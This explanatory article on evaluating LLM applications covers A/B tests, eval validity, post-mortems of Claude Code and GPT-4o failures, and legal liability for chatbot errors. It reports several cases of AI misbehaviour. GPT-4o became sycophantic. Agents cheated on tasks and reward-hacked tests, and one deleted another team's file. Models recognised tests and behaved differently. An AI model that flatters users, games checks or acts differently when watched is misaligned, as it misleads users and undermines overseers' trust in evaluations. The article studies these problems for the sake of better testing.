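A version can pass every check and still harm customers, as Anthropic found with several releases in spring 2026, so careful teams release new versions to a few people first. Nubank starts them at 1 to 5 percent of traffic and watches satisfaction, errors and requests for a person. Those percentages would give a smaller company too few conversations to learn from. The retailer has 100,000 conversations a year, or about 274 a day, so 1 percent would be about three a day. It might start at 10 percent and have someone read every trace for the first few days.

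The team then monitors the live system. Husain and Shankar recommend grading a sample of traces after the conversations end, and investigating when the lower end of the confidence interval crosses the threshold. Complaints and thumbs-down ratings reveal problems nobody expected, but few users leave them, and those who do rarely explain what went wrong.

An A/B test can show whether a new version caused a change, because it assigns customers to versions at random. Monitoring alone can't, because the customers or the season may have changed too. In November 2026 the monitoring company Datadog added a feature for comparing versions of an agent on live traffic, according to InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026). But A/B tests are slow. Detecting a fall from 80 to 77 percent takes about 2,900 conversations per version, since the two groups contain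 different customers. The retailer would need three weeks to collect that many, even if it split its customers evenly between the versions.

GitHub's experience shows why the wait can be worthwhile. A new Copilot model had improved on an offline test of code completion, but users dismissed 12 percent more of its suggestions and kept 13 percent less suggested code after 30 seconds. The two comparisons had different baselines, because the offline test left out one of the two models that the new one was replacing. After Gong and colleagues changed how the editor handled and displayed suggestions, a further test of the same model showed no significant loss of kept code.

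A guardrail checks an input or output during the run and blocks or replaces it if necessary. It can therefore stop a bad reply from reaching the customer, whereas evals and A/B tests only measure behaviour. (Experimenters also use "guardrail" for a metric that must not get worse.) Husain and Shankar want guardrails to be fast, simple and aimed at clear-cut harm, such as leaked personal data. The retailer's check for payments over $100 is a good example.

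An LLM judge is usually too slow and too error-prone to be used to block bad replies. If 2 percent of replies made improper promises, the retailer's judge for detecting them would block three good replies for every bad one. In medicine, where a bad reply can do far more harm, a company might accept that ratio.

### Spotify's case for checking evals against experiments

*Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, published by Spotify in May 2026, argues against skipping A/B tests to save time, even though a test takes weeks and an eval takes hours. Only about 12 percent of Spotify's A/B tests end in a shipped positive result, but about 64 percent produce what it calls valid learning, such as ruling out an idea or catching a regression. Its teams roll back about 42 percent of launched experiments to prevent harm to secondary metrics, including crash rates, session length and how many users stay. Spotify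 says no eval had flagged those problems.

Spotify explains this with a distinction between verification and validation much like the one metrologists draw. An eval can verify that the output meets a written standard, but only an experiment can show that meeting the standard is good for users. An experiment can also reveal harm in areas the eval doesn't cover. For example, an LLM judge could flag recommendations that don't suit a listener and later confirm that a fix had reduced them, but it would take an experiment to show whether listeners then trusted the service more and stayed longer.

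Evals should come before experiments, to filter out weak candidates. Suppose 12 ideas in 100 are good, and the evals pass 80 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the others. About 36 ideas go on to an experiment, and about ten of those are good. The share of good ideas among those tested rises from 12 to 27 percent, but the evals also reject about two good ideas.

Spotify also recommends running the judge on the outputs of both versions after each experiment. This calibrates the evals against what users do and shows over time how much weight to give the evals. Spotify doesn't rule out that evals could one day replace some experiments.

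The percentages show how often a change that looked good enough to test harms something else. They aren't an error rate for LLM evals, because they seem to cover Spotify's experiments in general, and Spotify doesn't report how many of the changes had passed an LLM eval. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* adds that a low success rate is no reason to stop experimenting, because managing risk is one of the main purposes of experiments.

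### How well do eval scores predict what users do?

Few companies have published such comparisons, and the results are mixed. The most favourable come from Nubank, where Gupta and colleagues compared versions of the card-delivery agent and found that those with lower failure rates on the evals had more satisfied customers. The two versions with the largest offline improvement, 20 to 25 points, also had the largest gain in satisfaction, 37 points, while one that barely improved offline had almost no gain. They report no correlation coefficient, and later versions also had more tools. The evals had already eliminated low-scoring candidates, so the comparison can't show whether customers would have liked any of them.

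Nubank's later work reports a correlation of 0.74 between evaluator scores on simulated and real conversations. The figure doesn't measure how well those scores track customer satisfaction, and it is based on four versions. With four data points, two unrelated measures would correlate at least that strongly about a quarter of the time.

Gong and colleagues had more data from GitHub, but their result was less encouraging. They compared five offline benchmarks with the outcomes of 20 A/B tests and found no significant correlations after correcting for the number of comparisons. One benchmark's total score correlated weakly with the number of accepted suggestions (rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.05 in the project's two phases) and much more strongly with the number that developers dismissed (0.84 and 0.60), so it may have been measuring mainly how often the model made suggestions. Another benchmark,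 designed to imitate live use, did better, since models with a higher ratio of accepted to rejected suggestions offline had fewer dismissals in both phases.

*A/B Agent* reports that a judge's correctness scores for proposed strategies had a correlation of 0.74 with the strategies' results in A/B tests, while its overall scores had a correlation of 0.67. By contrast, *When LLM-as-Judge Metrics and User Preferences Diverge* (2025) describes a system that users preferred more than 70 percent of the time, although a metric rated it only 55 percent correct. The metric had counted every true fact beyond the reference answer as an error.

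A judge's accuracy at predicting A/B tests can be misleading because it depends on how many of the tests succeeded. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that public collections of A/B tests on web pages consist mostly of successes, so a judge that always picks the changed page is right 75 to 85 percent of the time. At Spotify, where about 12 percent of tests end in a shipped improvement, the same judge would usually be wrong.

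### When can a team skip the experiment?

A weak correlation doesn't prove that an eval is useless, because noise in both measurements hides part of the relationship. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a paper from Spotify, works through an invented support agent whose eval explains 60 percent of the variation in how changes affect customers. Real differences between changes account for 80 percent of the variation in eval results and 50 percent of the variation in A/B results, and the rest is chance. The share a team would observe is:

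0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.24, or 24 percent

A team can correct for this if it knows the standard errors of its evals and experiments. It can then sort new changes into those to ship, drop or test. In the same example, a change that improves the eval score by 2.94 points should raise the share of problems solved by about 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The chance that it does no good or does harm is therefore 10 percent. If the company accepts that risk, it can ship any change with a larger gain and drop any change that lowers the score by more than 3.02 points. These rules settle 20 percent of changes. The other 80 percent still need an A/B test, even though the eval is good.

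Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline tests from the news site Upworthy. A judge rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and after the correction its ratings explained about 2 percent of the variation in clicks. The rule would have required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline went to an A/B test. Because clarity and clicks are different goals, the result provides little evidence about evals designed to predict clicks, but it does show that the rule prevented reliance on a poor predictor.

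The method needs many past experiments on similar changes. The example assumes 200, which would take the retailer more than a decade at three weeks per test. A history of prompt edits may not apply to a change of model, and pooling two kinds of change can create a strong correlation that neither has alone. The retailer can still record the change in eval score beside each A/B test result, but until it has far more results, it should run an A/B test on any change that could seriously harm customers.

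A company that ships changes based on evals alone no longer measures how users respond to them, so it can't check whether the evals still predict that response. Schultzberg recommends continuing to A/B test a random sample of these changes.

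## Why do systems that pass their evals still fail?

Several AI companies have released systems that passed their evals and then served users badly. Some have published post-mortems explaining what went wrong and why. Companies write post-mortems about failures that users noticed, so these reports show how testing fails but not how often. A passing score predicts good service only if five conditions hold: the cases include the situations users meet, the grader judges them correctly, the test is sensitive enough to register a harmful change, the system tested matches the one in production, and the people who read the result make a sound decision.

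The most detailed account is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April 2026. Claude Code is an agent that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Users had complained for weeks that it had got worse, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes to the product around the model.

| Change to Claude Code | Shipped | Repaired | Days in effect |
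|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline. Two were in effect at once from 26 March to 7 April, and none from 10 to 16 April. Anthropic began investigating in early March. At first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evals nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

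An outsider did find a pattern in the traces, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Stella Laurenzo independently audited 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code before changing it towards editing straight away. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms fit the three causes.

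### A small loss that users rejected

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. More thinking generally gives better output, but the user waits longer and reaches their usage limit sooner. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. For some users, the model then thought for so long that the program seemed frozen.

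In Anthropic's evals, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with a much shorter wait on most tasks, so on 4 March Anthropic made medium the default in Claude Code. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium. On 7 April it restored the old default, after users said they would rather have higher intelligence by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks. The evals had shown the loss in intelligence, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter. InfoQ nevertheless counts this among the problems that the evals missed.

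A small average loss can be a large loss for some users. Suppose medium effort does as well as high effort on the 90 tasks in 100 that are routine, but succeeds on only 50 percent of the other ten, compared with 70 percent for high effort. The average falls by only 2 points, but a programmer who uses the agent mainly for hard problems loses nearly 20. Anthropic hasn't published results by difficulty, so this is only one possible explanation. A team facing the same choice could break the score down by difficulty before deciding.

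Usage data can also mislead, because people often leave defaults alone whether they like them or not. A company that looked only at how many users changed the setting might have concluded that those who stayed on medium were content. An A/B test of the two defaults, with satisfaction among its measures, would have been better evidence.

### Conditions the tests never reached

Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new message, so the model can see why it made an edit. To save time and money, Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy of the conversation and discard it after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after more than an hour, the servers had to process the whole conversation again anyway, so Anthropic decided to shorten it by removing the old reasoning once, at that point.

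A bug in the 26 March change made Claude Code keep removing reasoning on every later turn, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was lost. The model had less and less record of why it had chosen its course, so it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The repeated deletions also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes are why some users used up their allowances unexpectedly fast.

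The change had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product through a task), automated verification and use by Anthropic's staff. But the bug appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour, so a test that starts a new session and finishes in minutes could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One, on message queues, ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

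Anthropic calls these idle sessions a corner case, but they are normal for Willison (2026). In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post that takes its title from Anthropic's, he says he has 11 of them open and closed dozens more a few days earlier. He estimates that he spends more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones. One expert programmer isn't a typical user, but a company can check its logs to see how many people work this way.

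The standard advice to start every trial from a clean environment can create the same blind spot. The retailer's evaluation harness resets the database and opens a new conversation each time, so no trial covers a customer who asks about the kettle at noon and comes back at six. The team can keep the reset and cover this case by loading a saved conversation at the start of the task and moving the test clock forward six hours. A similar unit test would probably have exposed Anthropic's bug by resuming an old session, sending three messages, and checking that the third request still contained the reasoning from the first.

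An earlier failure at Anthropic also came from a mismatch between testing and production. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which the company published in September 2025, describes three faults in the servers that run its models. In one of them, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer conversations, and users got worse replies. The fault began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8 percent of requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished installing the fix on its own platforms and Google's by 16 September.

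A team that runs evals only after its own edits would have had no reason to run any, just as with a silent model update. An eval that bypasses the production routing also can't detect a routing error. In response, Anthropic decided to run quality evals continuously on its production systems.

A fault in a small share of requests can still reach many people. Someone who sends 45 requests, each with a 0.8 percent chance of a bad reply, has a 30 percent chance of getting at least one. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message during the incident, although the increase in misrouting after 29 August contributed to that figure. The system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people had one bad reply after another while others noticed nothing.

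### Changes too small for the test to detect

Claude Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic, this makes it smarter on hard problems but also uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, found no regression in the evals it ran, and shipped the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

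During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evals than before and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect, a method called ablation. One of those evals showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line in the 20 April release.

The original evals may have lacked the kind of task that the limit harmed, or they may have had too few such tasks, since it usually takes hundreds to detect a 3-point fall. Anthropic doesn't give the size of either set, so we can't tell from its report which explanation is right. Adding more tasks of the kinds already in the evals would make them more sensitive, but it wouldn't help if the harmed kind was missing.

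Running more evals also produces more false alarms. Suppose a team runs 20 evals on a harmless change, and each measured difference has a standard error of 2 points. The chance that at least one eval shows a drop of 3 points or more is about 75 percent. If the team runs the same 20 evals on two models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one eval shows such a drop for both models is about 9 percent. The agreement between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 is therefore better evidence than either drop alone. A team that sees an isolated drop should repeat that eval with new trials before attributing the drop to the prompt.

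A larger problem in 2025 was that evals could miss small drops in quality. Misrouting 0.8 percent of requests could have lowered a pass rate by at most 0.8 points, even if every misrouted request had failed. Detecting a fall from 80 to 79.2 percent would take about 40,000 tasks per version if each version were tested on different tasks. Anthropic wrote afterwards that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations".

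Anthropic's evals also missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. One of the three faults, which began on 25 August, occasionally made the models put Thai or Chinese characters in English replies or make obvious syntax errors in code. An agent that makes a syntax error may read the error message, correct the line and finish the task. A grader that checks only the finished program will pass it, even though the user waited longer and paid for the extra steps. A rise in steps or tokens per task could reveal such a fault well before the pass rate falls. Anthropic reversed the faulty configuration on 2 September and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

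The remaining fault was in the software that chooses each token. On Google's TPU chips, which run some of Anthropic's models, this software used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for some batch sizes it returned completely wrong ones. A workaround for a related problem had prevented this since December 2024, but Anthropic's engineers removed it in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. After that, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic undid the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September.

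Engineers finally reproduced the error with a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on the TPUs. Comparing results directly with a trusted reference is far more sensitive than averaging benchmark scores, because one completely wrong result is enough to prove a fault. Anthropic has since built evals that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions of its software.

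### When users preferred the worse version

An A/B test can miss a harmful change too. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

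The update combined several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal scores the model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

None of OpenAI's release evals measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. The problem was the choice of test cases, which covered other things, so the offline evals generally looked good.

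OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had just rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up, so a rise in those ratings during the test was weak evidence that the model had become more useful, however many users took part. Someone who gets enthusiastic support for a bad plan may well approve of the reply, and the harm comes later. Spotify's argument that experiments catch what evals miss therefore depends on what the experiment measures and for how long.

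Human testers came closest to catching the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy specifically. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The warning is easier to recognise in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have been uneasy about a version that turned out to be harmless, so it's unclear from one case how much weight a vague feeling deserves. But OpenAI could have delayed the release, instead of launching or cancelling it, to find out what felt off. Testers could have asked the model to assess the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the model consistently praised the plan more when it was the user's, the team would have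 had a measurable fault to discuss.

### Would the new procedures have caught these failures?

OpenAI added sycophancy to its release evals and now treats faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when an A/B test looks good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some versions before release. Hands-on testing is better suited to finding new faults than the sycophancy eval, which tests for one OpenAI already knows about, but it only helps if managers act on the results.

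Anthropic now runs a broad set of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to measure the effect of individual lines. These evals would probably have kept the length limit from being released, since a broader set did eventually reveal the drop in score. Staff also have new tools for reviewing prompt changes, and instructions to apply model-specific changes only to the intended model. Anthropic wrote the length limit while preparing for Opus 4.7, but it lowered the score of Opus 4.6 as well.

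Anthropic will also give any change that might reduce intelligence a soak period, in which people use it for a while before general release, and then roll it out gradually. These steps would have exposed fewer users to the lower reasoning effort while complaints came in. It is less clear that the new rules would have caught the deletion of earlier reasoning. Anthropic had presented that change as an efficiency improvement, so staff might not have classed it as a threat to intelligence. More staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code, but Anthropic had already tested public versions, and the display change had suppressed the bug in most of those sessions.

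Anthropic also reran its automated code reviewer on the change that contained the bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't, so the company is giving the reviewer access to more code. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises. Anthropic also didn't announce any evals that start from an idle session, which would test the neglected condition most directly.

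### Missed improvements and false ones

Evals can also make a team reject a better model. A faulty grader can cause this, as CORE-Bench's nearly did. So can unsuitable test cases, such as the single-attempt coding tasks Qodo first used to judge Claude Opus 4.5.

Short tasks are poor tests of a model's gains on longer work because they leave little room for improvement. Suppose a new model raises the chance of getting each step right from 99 to 99.5 percent, and a task succeeds only if every step does. On a three-step task, the success rate rises from 97.0 to 98.5 percent, a difference few evals would detect. On a 100-step task, it rises from 37 to 61 percent. According to Anthropic, the evals that Qodo built afterwards gave a much clearer picture of progress. Anthropic sells the model and gives no scores, so the case is useful as an illustration of the problem but is weak evidence of how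 large the gain was.

Real work can be just as poor at revealing differences between models. Willison used a preview of Opus 4.5 for most of the work on a new version of one of his programs, with 20 sets of changes across 39 files in two days. When the preview expired, he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He concluded that this kind of coding was a less effective way to judge a new model than he had expected. That is a fair conclusion for someone who wants to know what a model can do, but a company whose users bring only this kind of work might reasonably conclude that it doesn't need the new model yet.

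The opposite mistake is to see an improvement that isn't there. Marius Buleandra, of Anthropic's Applied AI team, ran an eval of an AI data analyst in which a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points. The gain seemed large enough to share with Anthropic's researchers, according to *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, an account of his talk by Arize, which sells evaluation software. Before sharing it, he read the transcripts and found that the newer model tended to cap the number of rows its database queries returned by adding LIMIT clauses, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After he repaired the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

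More trials wouldn't have helped Buleandra, because the nine-point difference could have been repeatable. A confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for a defect that affects one model more than the other. Arize doesn't say what the defect was or whether the product had it too. If the product had it, users of the newer model would have received more correct answers, but repairing the harness would have brought much of the same benefit without a new model. If only the test had the defect, users would have noticed little difference between the models.

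### Agents that cheat and models that suspect a test

An agent can also pass a task by cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. The highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

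How much cheating inflates a score depends on the tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 22 models passed an average of 41.5 percent of 23 cybersecurity tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions. In an experiment reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round when they knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The UK's AI Security Institute treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds because the language model it uses to detect cheating may miss some. A team can't correct its own score by subtracting one of these rates, so it has to inspect the traces of trials that passed. This inspection matters most when comparing two models, because the one that cheats more may get the higher score.

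A model may also behave differently because it treats the situation as a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Anthropic looked for signs of this test awareness inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. A judge found that in 43 percent of the transcripts, the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

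The 43 percent means that good conduct in an obvious test is weaker evidence of good conduct with customers. It is not a rate of misbehaviour, so nobody can use it to correct a score. The retailer can make its tests less obvious by replacing customers called "Test User" and orders numbered 12345 with realistic records. It can also grade live conversations by the same criteria as its evals. If the assistant checks customers' identities in 99 percent of trials but only 93 percent of similar live conversations, the team should trust the lower figure until it can explain the difference.

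## Does every consequential deployment need evals?

Evals miss some failures, and several good products began without any, so a company may reasonably ask whether it needs them. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. Nobody can work out everything an LLM application will do by reading its code and prompts.
2. A change to one part can alter behaviour that the person making the change had no reason to check.
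3. A demonstration covers only a tiny share of what users will ask.
4. When a consequential system goes wrong, much of the cost falls on people who didn't choose the risk and often can't see the error.
5. Anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk should first take reasonable steps to find out how large it is.

If all five are true, somebody has to measure the system's behaviour before release.

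There is good evidence for the claims about the technology. Commey's generic prompt rules, for example, looked harmless but made one system much worse. Demonstrations mislead because they include too few conversations to reliably show rare failures. If an assistant mishandles 2 percent of conversations, a demonstration of ten conversations will contain no failure 82 percent of the time (0.98 to the power of 10). The last premise is a moral claim, but most people already apply it to lifts and medicines.

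A sceptic can accept all five premises and still dispute the conclusion, because a company can sometimes remove a risk instead of measuring it. If code blocks every payment above $100, the retailer doesn't need to know how often its assistant would otherwise exceed that limit. The conclusion also requires only graded runs on known cases, not an LLM judge or special software. A refunds manager can run an eval by putting 50 written cases through the assistant and marking the results in a spreadsheet.

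### What makes a deployment consequential

Whether a deployment is consequential depends on the severity, reversibility and scale of its errors. Severity is how much the worst plausible error would harm the person it affects. Reversibility is whether someone can notice the error and undo it in time. Scale is how many people the error could reach before the company finds it.

| Deployment | Worst plausible error | Can someone undo it? | Who is exposed? |
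|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that suggests names for meeting rooms | A silly name | Yes, by ignoring it | A few staff |
| Coding agent whose changes a programmer reads | A bug in the program | Usually, by restoring the old version | The programmer, then the program's users |
| Refund assistant | A false promise, or money sent to a stranger | Only if somebody notices | 100,000 conversations a year |
| Symptom checker | A patient with a brain haemorrhage stays at home | No | Everyone who relies on it |

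High severity alone makes a deployment consequential, even if the system is used for a single decision about one patient. Scale can also make a small error matter. An assistant that wastes one minute for each of ten million people wastes about 19 years in total. An irreversible error matters only if it does some harm.

A deployment can become consequential without any change to its code. If the retailer first gives its assistant to the refunds desk, staff will catch most of the mistakes because they know the policy. When the retailer opens the same assistant to customers, they are less likely to notice the mistakes because they don't know the policy.

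### A bereavement fare

A well-known legal case about a chatbot's mistake began in November 2022. On the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which ruled out applications after the trip.

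Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights there and back, and applied for the reduced fare within a week. After weeks of emails, a representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page, because customers have no reason to know which part of a website to trust.

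Air Canada's chatbot may not have used AI, though PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the case as an example of AI inventing a policy. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that it's unclear whether the chatbot used AI. Moffatt's conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a person may well have written the reply in advance. If so, careful proofreading would have been enough to catch the error.

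Either way, someone at the airline could have tested for this by going through its policy pages and writing one or two questions for each. For the bereavement fare page, a customer might write, "My grandmother died this morning and I have to fly tomorrow. Can I claim the reduced fare when I get back?" Under the policy on that page, a reply fails if it invites the customer to apply after travel. If the reply was a fixed text, a single trial would have exposed the mistake. If a language model wrote the reply and made the mistake one time in five, ten trials would have had an 89 percent chance of exposing it.

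An airline has many fare rules and exceptions, so this task looks more obvious in hindsight than it was. But the airline could have checked the chatbot against its own policy pages without foreseeing this particular mistake.

An award of C$812.02 would pay for very little engineering, so fear of such awards gives a company little reason to test. The case for testing is stronger if other customers relied on the same reply and never complained. If 500 customers had each lost as much as Moffatt, they would have lost about C$325,000 in total, and the airline would have paid none of it unless they claimed. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore test too little.

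### False accusations in search summaries

A more recent case concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for summaries that linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that none of the cited sources made this connection. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources themselves, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google said it planned to appeal (London Mercury, *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*), so the ruling may not stand.

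Google couldn't have written a test for every company, but it could have tested for this kind of error without knowing anything about the two publishers. For research agents, Anthropic recommends "groundedness checks", in which a grader verifies that the retrieved sources support each claim. A tester could search for thousands of small businesses with words like "scam" or "complaint" and count the accusations that no source supports.

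Such a test would measure the risk but might not have protected these publishers. Suppose Google graded 3,000 summaries about businesses and found no false accusation. By the rule of three, the true rate would probably be below 0.1 percent. If Google produced a million such summaries a day, up to 1,000 businesses could still be falsely accused daily. The result would help managers decide whether to show summaries for these searches. To protect a particular business, Google would need a guardrail that checks each accusation before anyone sees it.

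The ruling is evidence that unsupported claims do harm, but it doesn't show that a lack of evals caused them, since Google may well have tested for such claims before the release.

### What the law requires

Both rulings held a company responsible for a false statement after it had caused harm. Consumer law works similarly. In November 2026 New Zealand's Commerce Commission published guidance on how existing law applies to AI. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) explains that a business can be liable if its chatbot promises a refund policy the business doesn't offer, even if it bought the chatbot from another company. A refund assistant could easily make such a promise. Liability gives the retailer a reason to prevent false promises but doesn't require any particular method.

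The European Union's AI Act will require testing only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components of regulated products, and systems for listed purposes such as choosing job applicants or scoring people's credit. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, these systems must be tested before they go on the market, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to their intended purpose.

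Each part of that phrase matters. Setting the threshold beforehand stops a company from lowering its standard after a disappointing result. Criteria drift needn't prevent this, since the company can freeze its criteria before the final test. A probabilistic threshold allows for occasional failures, so a company could require, for example, 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of decisions break a rule. Since the threshold must suit the intended purpose, a high score on a general model benchmark would probably not be enough.

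Two other articles extend the duty beyond the release test. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after it goes on the market.

None of these duties applies yet. The main ones were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation published on 24 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). A company that follows an official standard is presumed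 to comply with the corresponding requirements. By October only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, so companies still have little official help in choosing a threshold.

The retailer's assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk category, because answering customers' questions about refunds isn't one of the listed purposes. The AI Act therefore supports the argument for evals in areas such as hiring and credit, but not for every deployment that can cost people money.

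In the United States, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends testing AI systems before deployment and regularly during use, but companies can choose whether to follow it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices more closely. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise planned changes to a device's AI in advance. The plan has to describe the changes and their risks, the tests, and the results that the manufacturer will accept. In effect, the manufacturer commits to an eval with a release threshold each time it makes one of those changes.

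### The Claude Code example

LangWatch, which sells evaluation software, reports in *Are evals dead?* that people who call evals useless mainly argue that Claude Code and many other coding agents don't have any. Claude Code did become very popular after an informal start. Anthropic writes that its development began with fast iteration based on feedback from staff and outside users, and that teams can get "surprisingly far" with manual testing and intuition.

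According to the same account, Anthropic later added evals, first for narrow matters such as concise replies and file edits, then for harder ones such as over-engineered code. In Anthropic's experience, the informal approach tends to stop working when users report that an agent has got worse and the team can't tell whether they're right.

By 2026 evals had become part of the Claude Code team's routine. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that the team runs its whole eval set on each new model before replacing the old one. The team isn't completely confident that a prompt edit will help, but it checks the edit against outside evals and a larger internal collection. It also turns users' complaints into evals, such as complaints that Claude Code tells them to go to sleep, or that it finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether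 to continue.

Feedback remains just as important to the team. The team gives new features to Anthropic's staff first and releases only those that enough staff keep using. No eval could replace this, because a feature can work without people wanting it.

The team tests its riskiest features most formally. Auto mode lets Claude Code act without asking permission at every step, so a hidden malicious instruction could do real damage. Anthropic ran its own evals on it and hired several outside groups to attack it. The team was similarly cautious about letting Claude review code without a person. At first, people reviewed every change. The team removed human review only for parts of the code where Claude was catching every issue, and when a change later causes an incident, the team adds it to an eval set.

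Claude Code's early success therefore supports the narrower claim that a team can build a good first version without written evals if its users are experts who quickly notice, undo and report mistakes. Programmers can run the code an agent writes and restore the old version if it fails, but a retailer's customer who reads that a refund is on its way can't check the refunds table to see whether it was issued.

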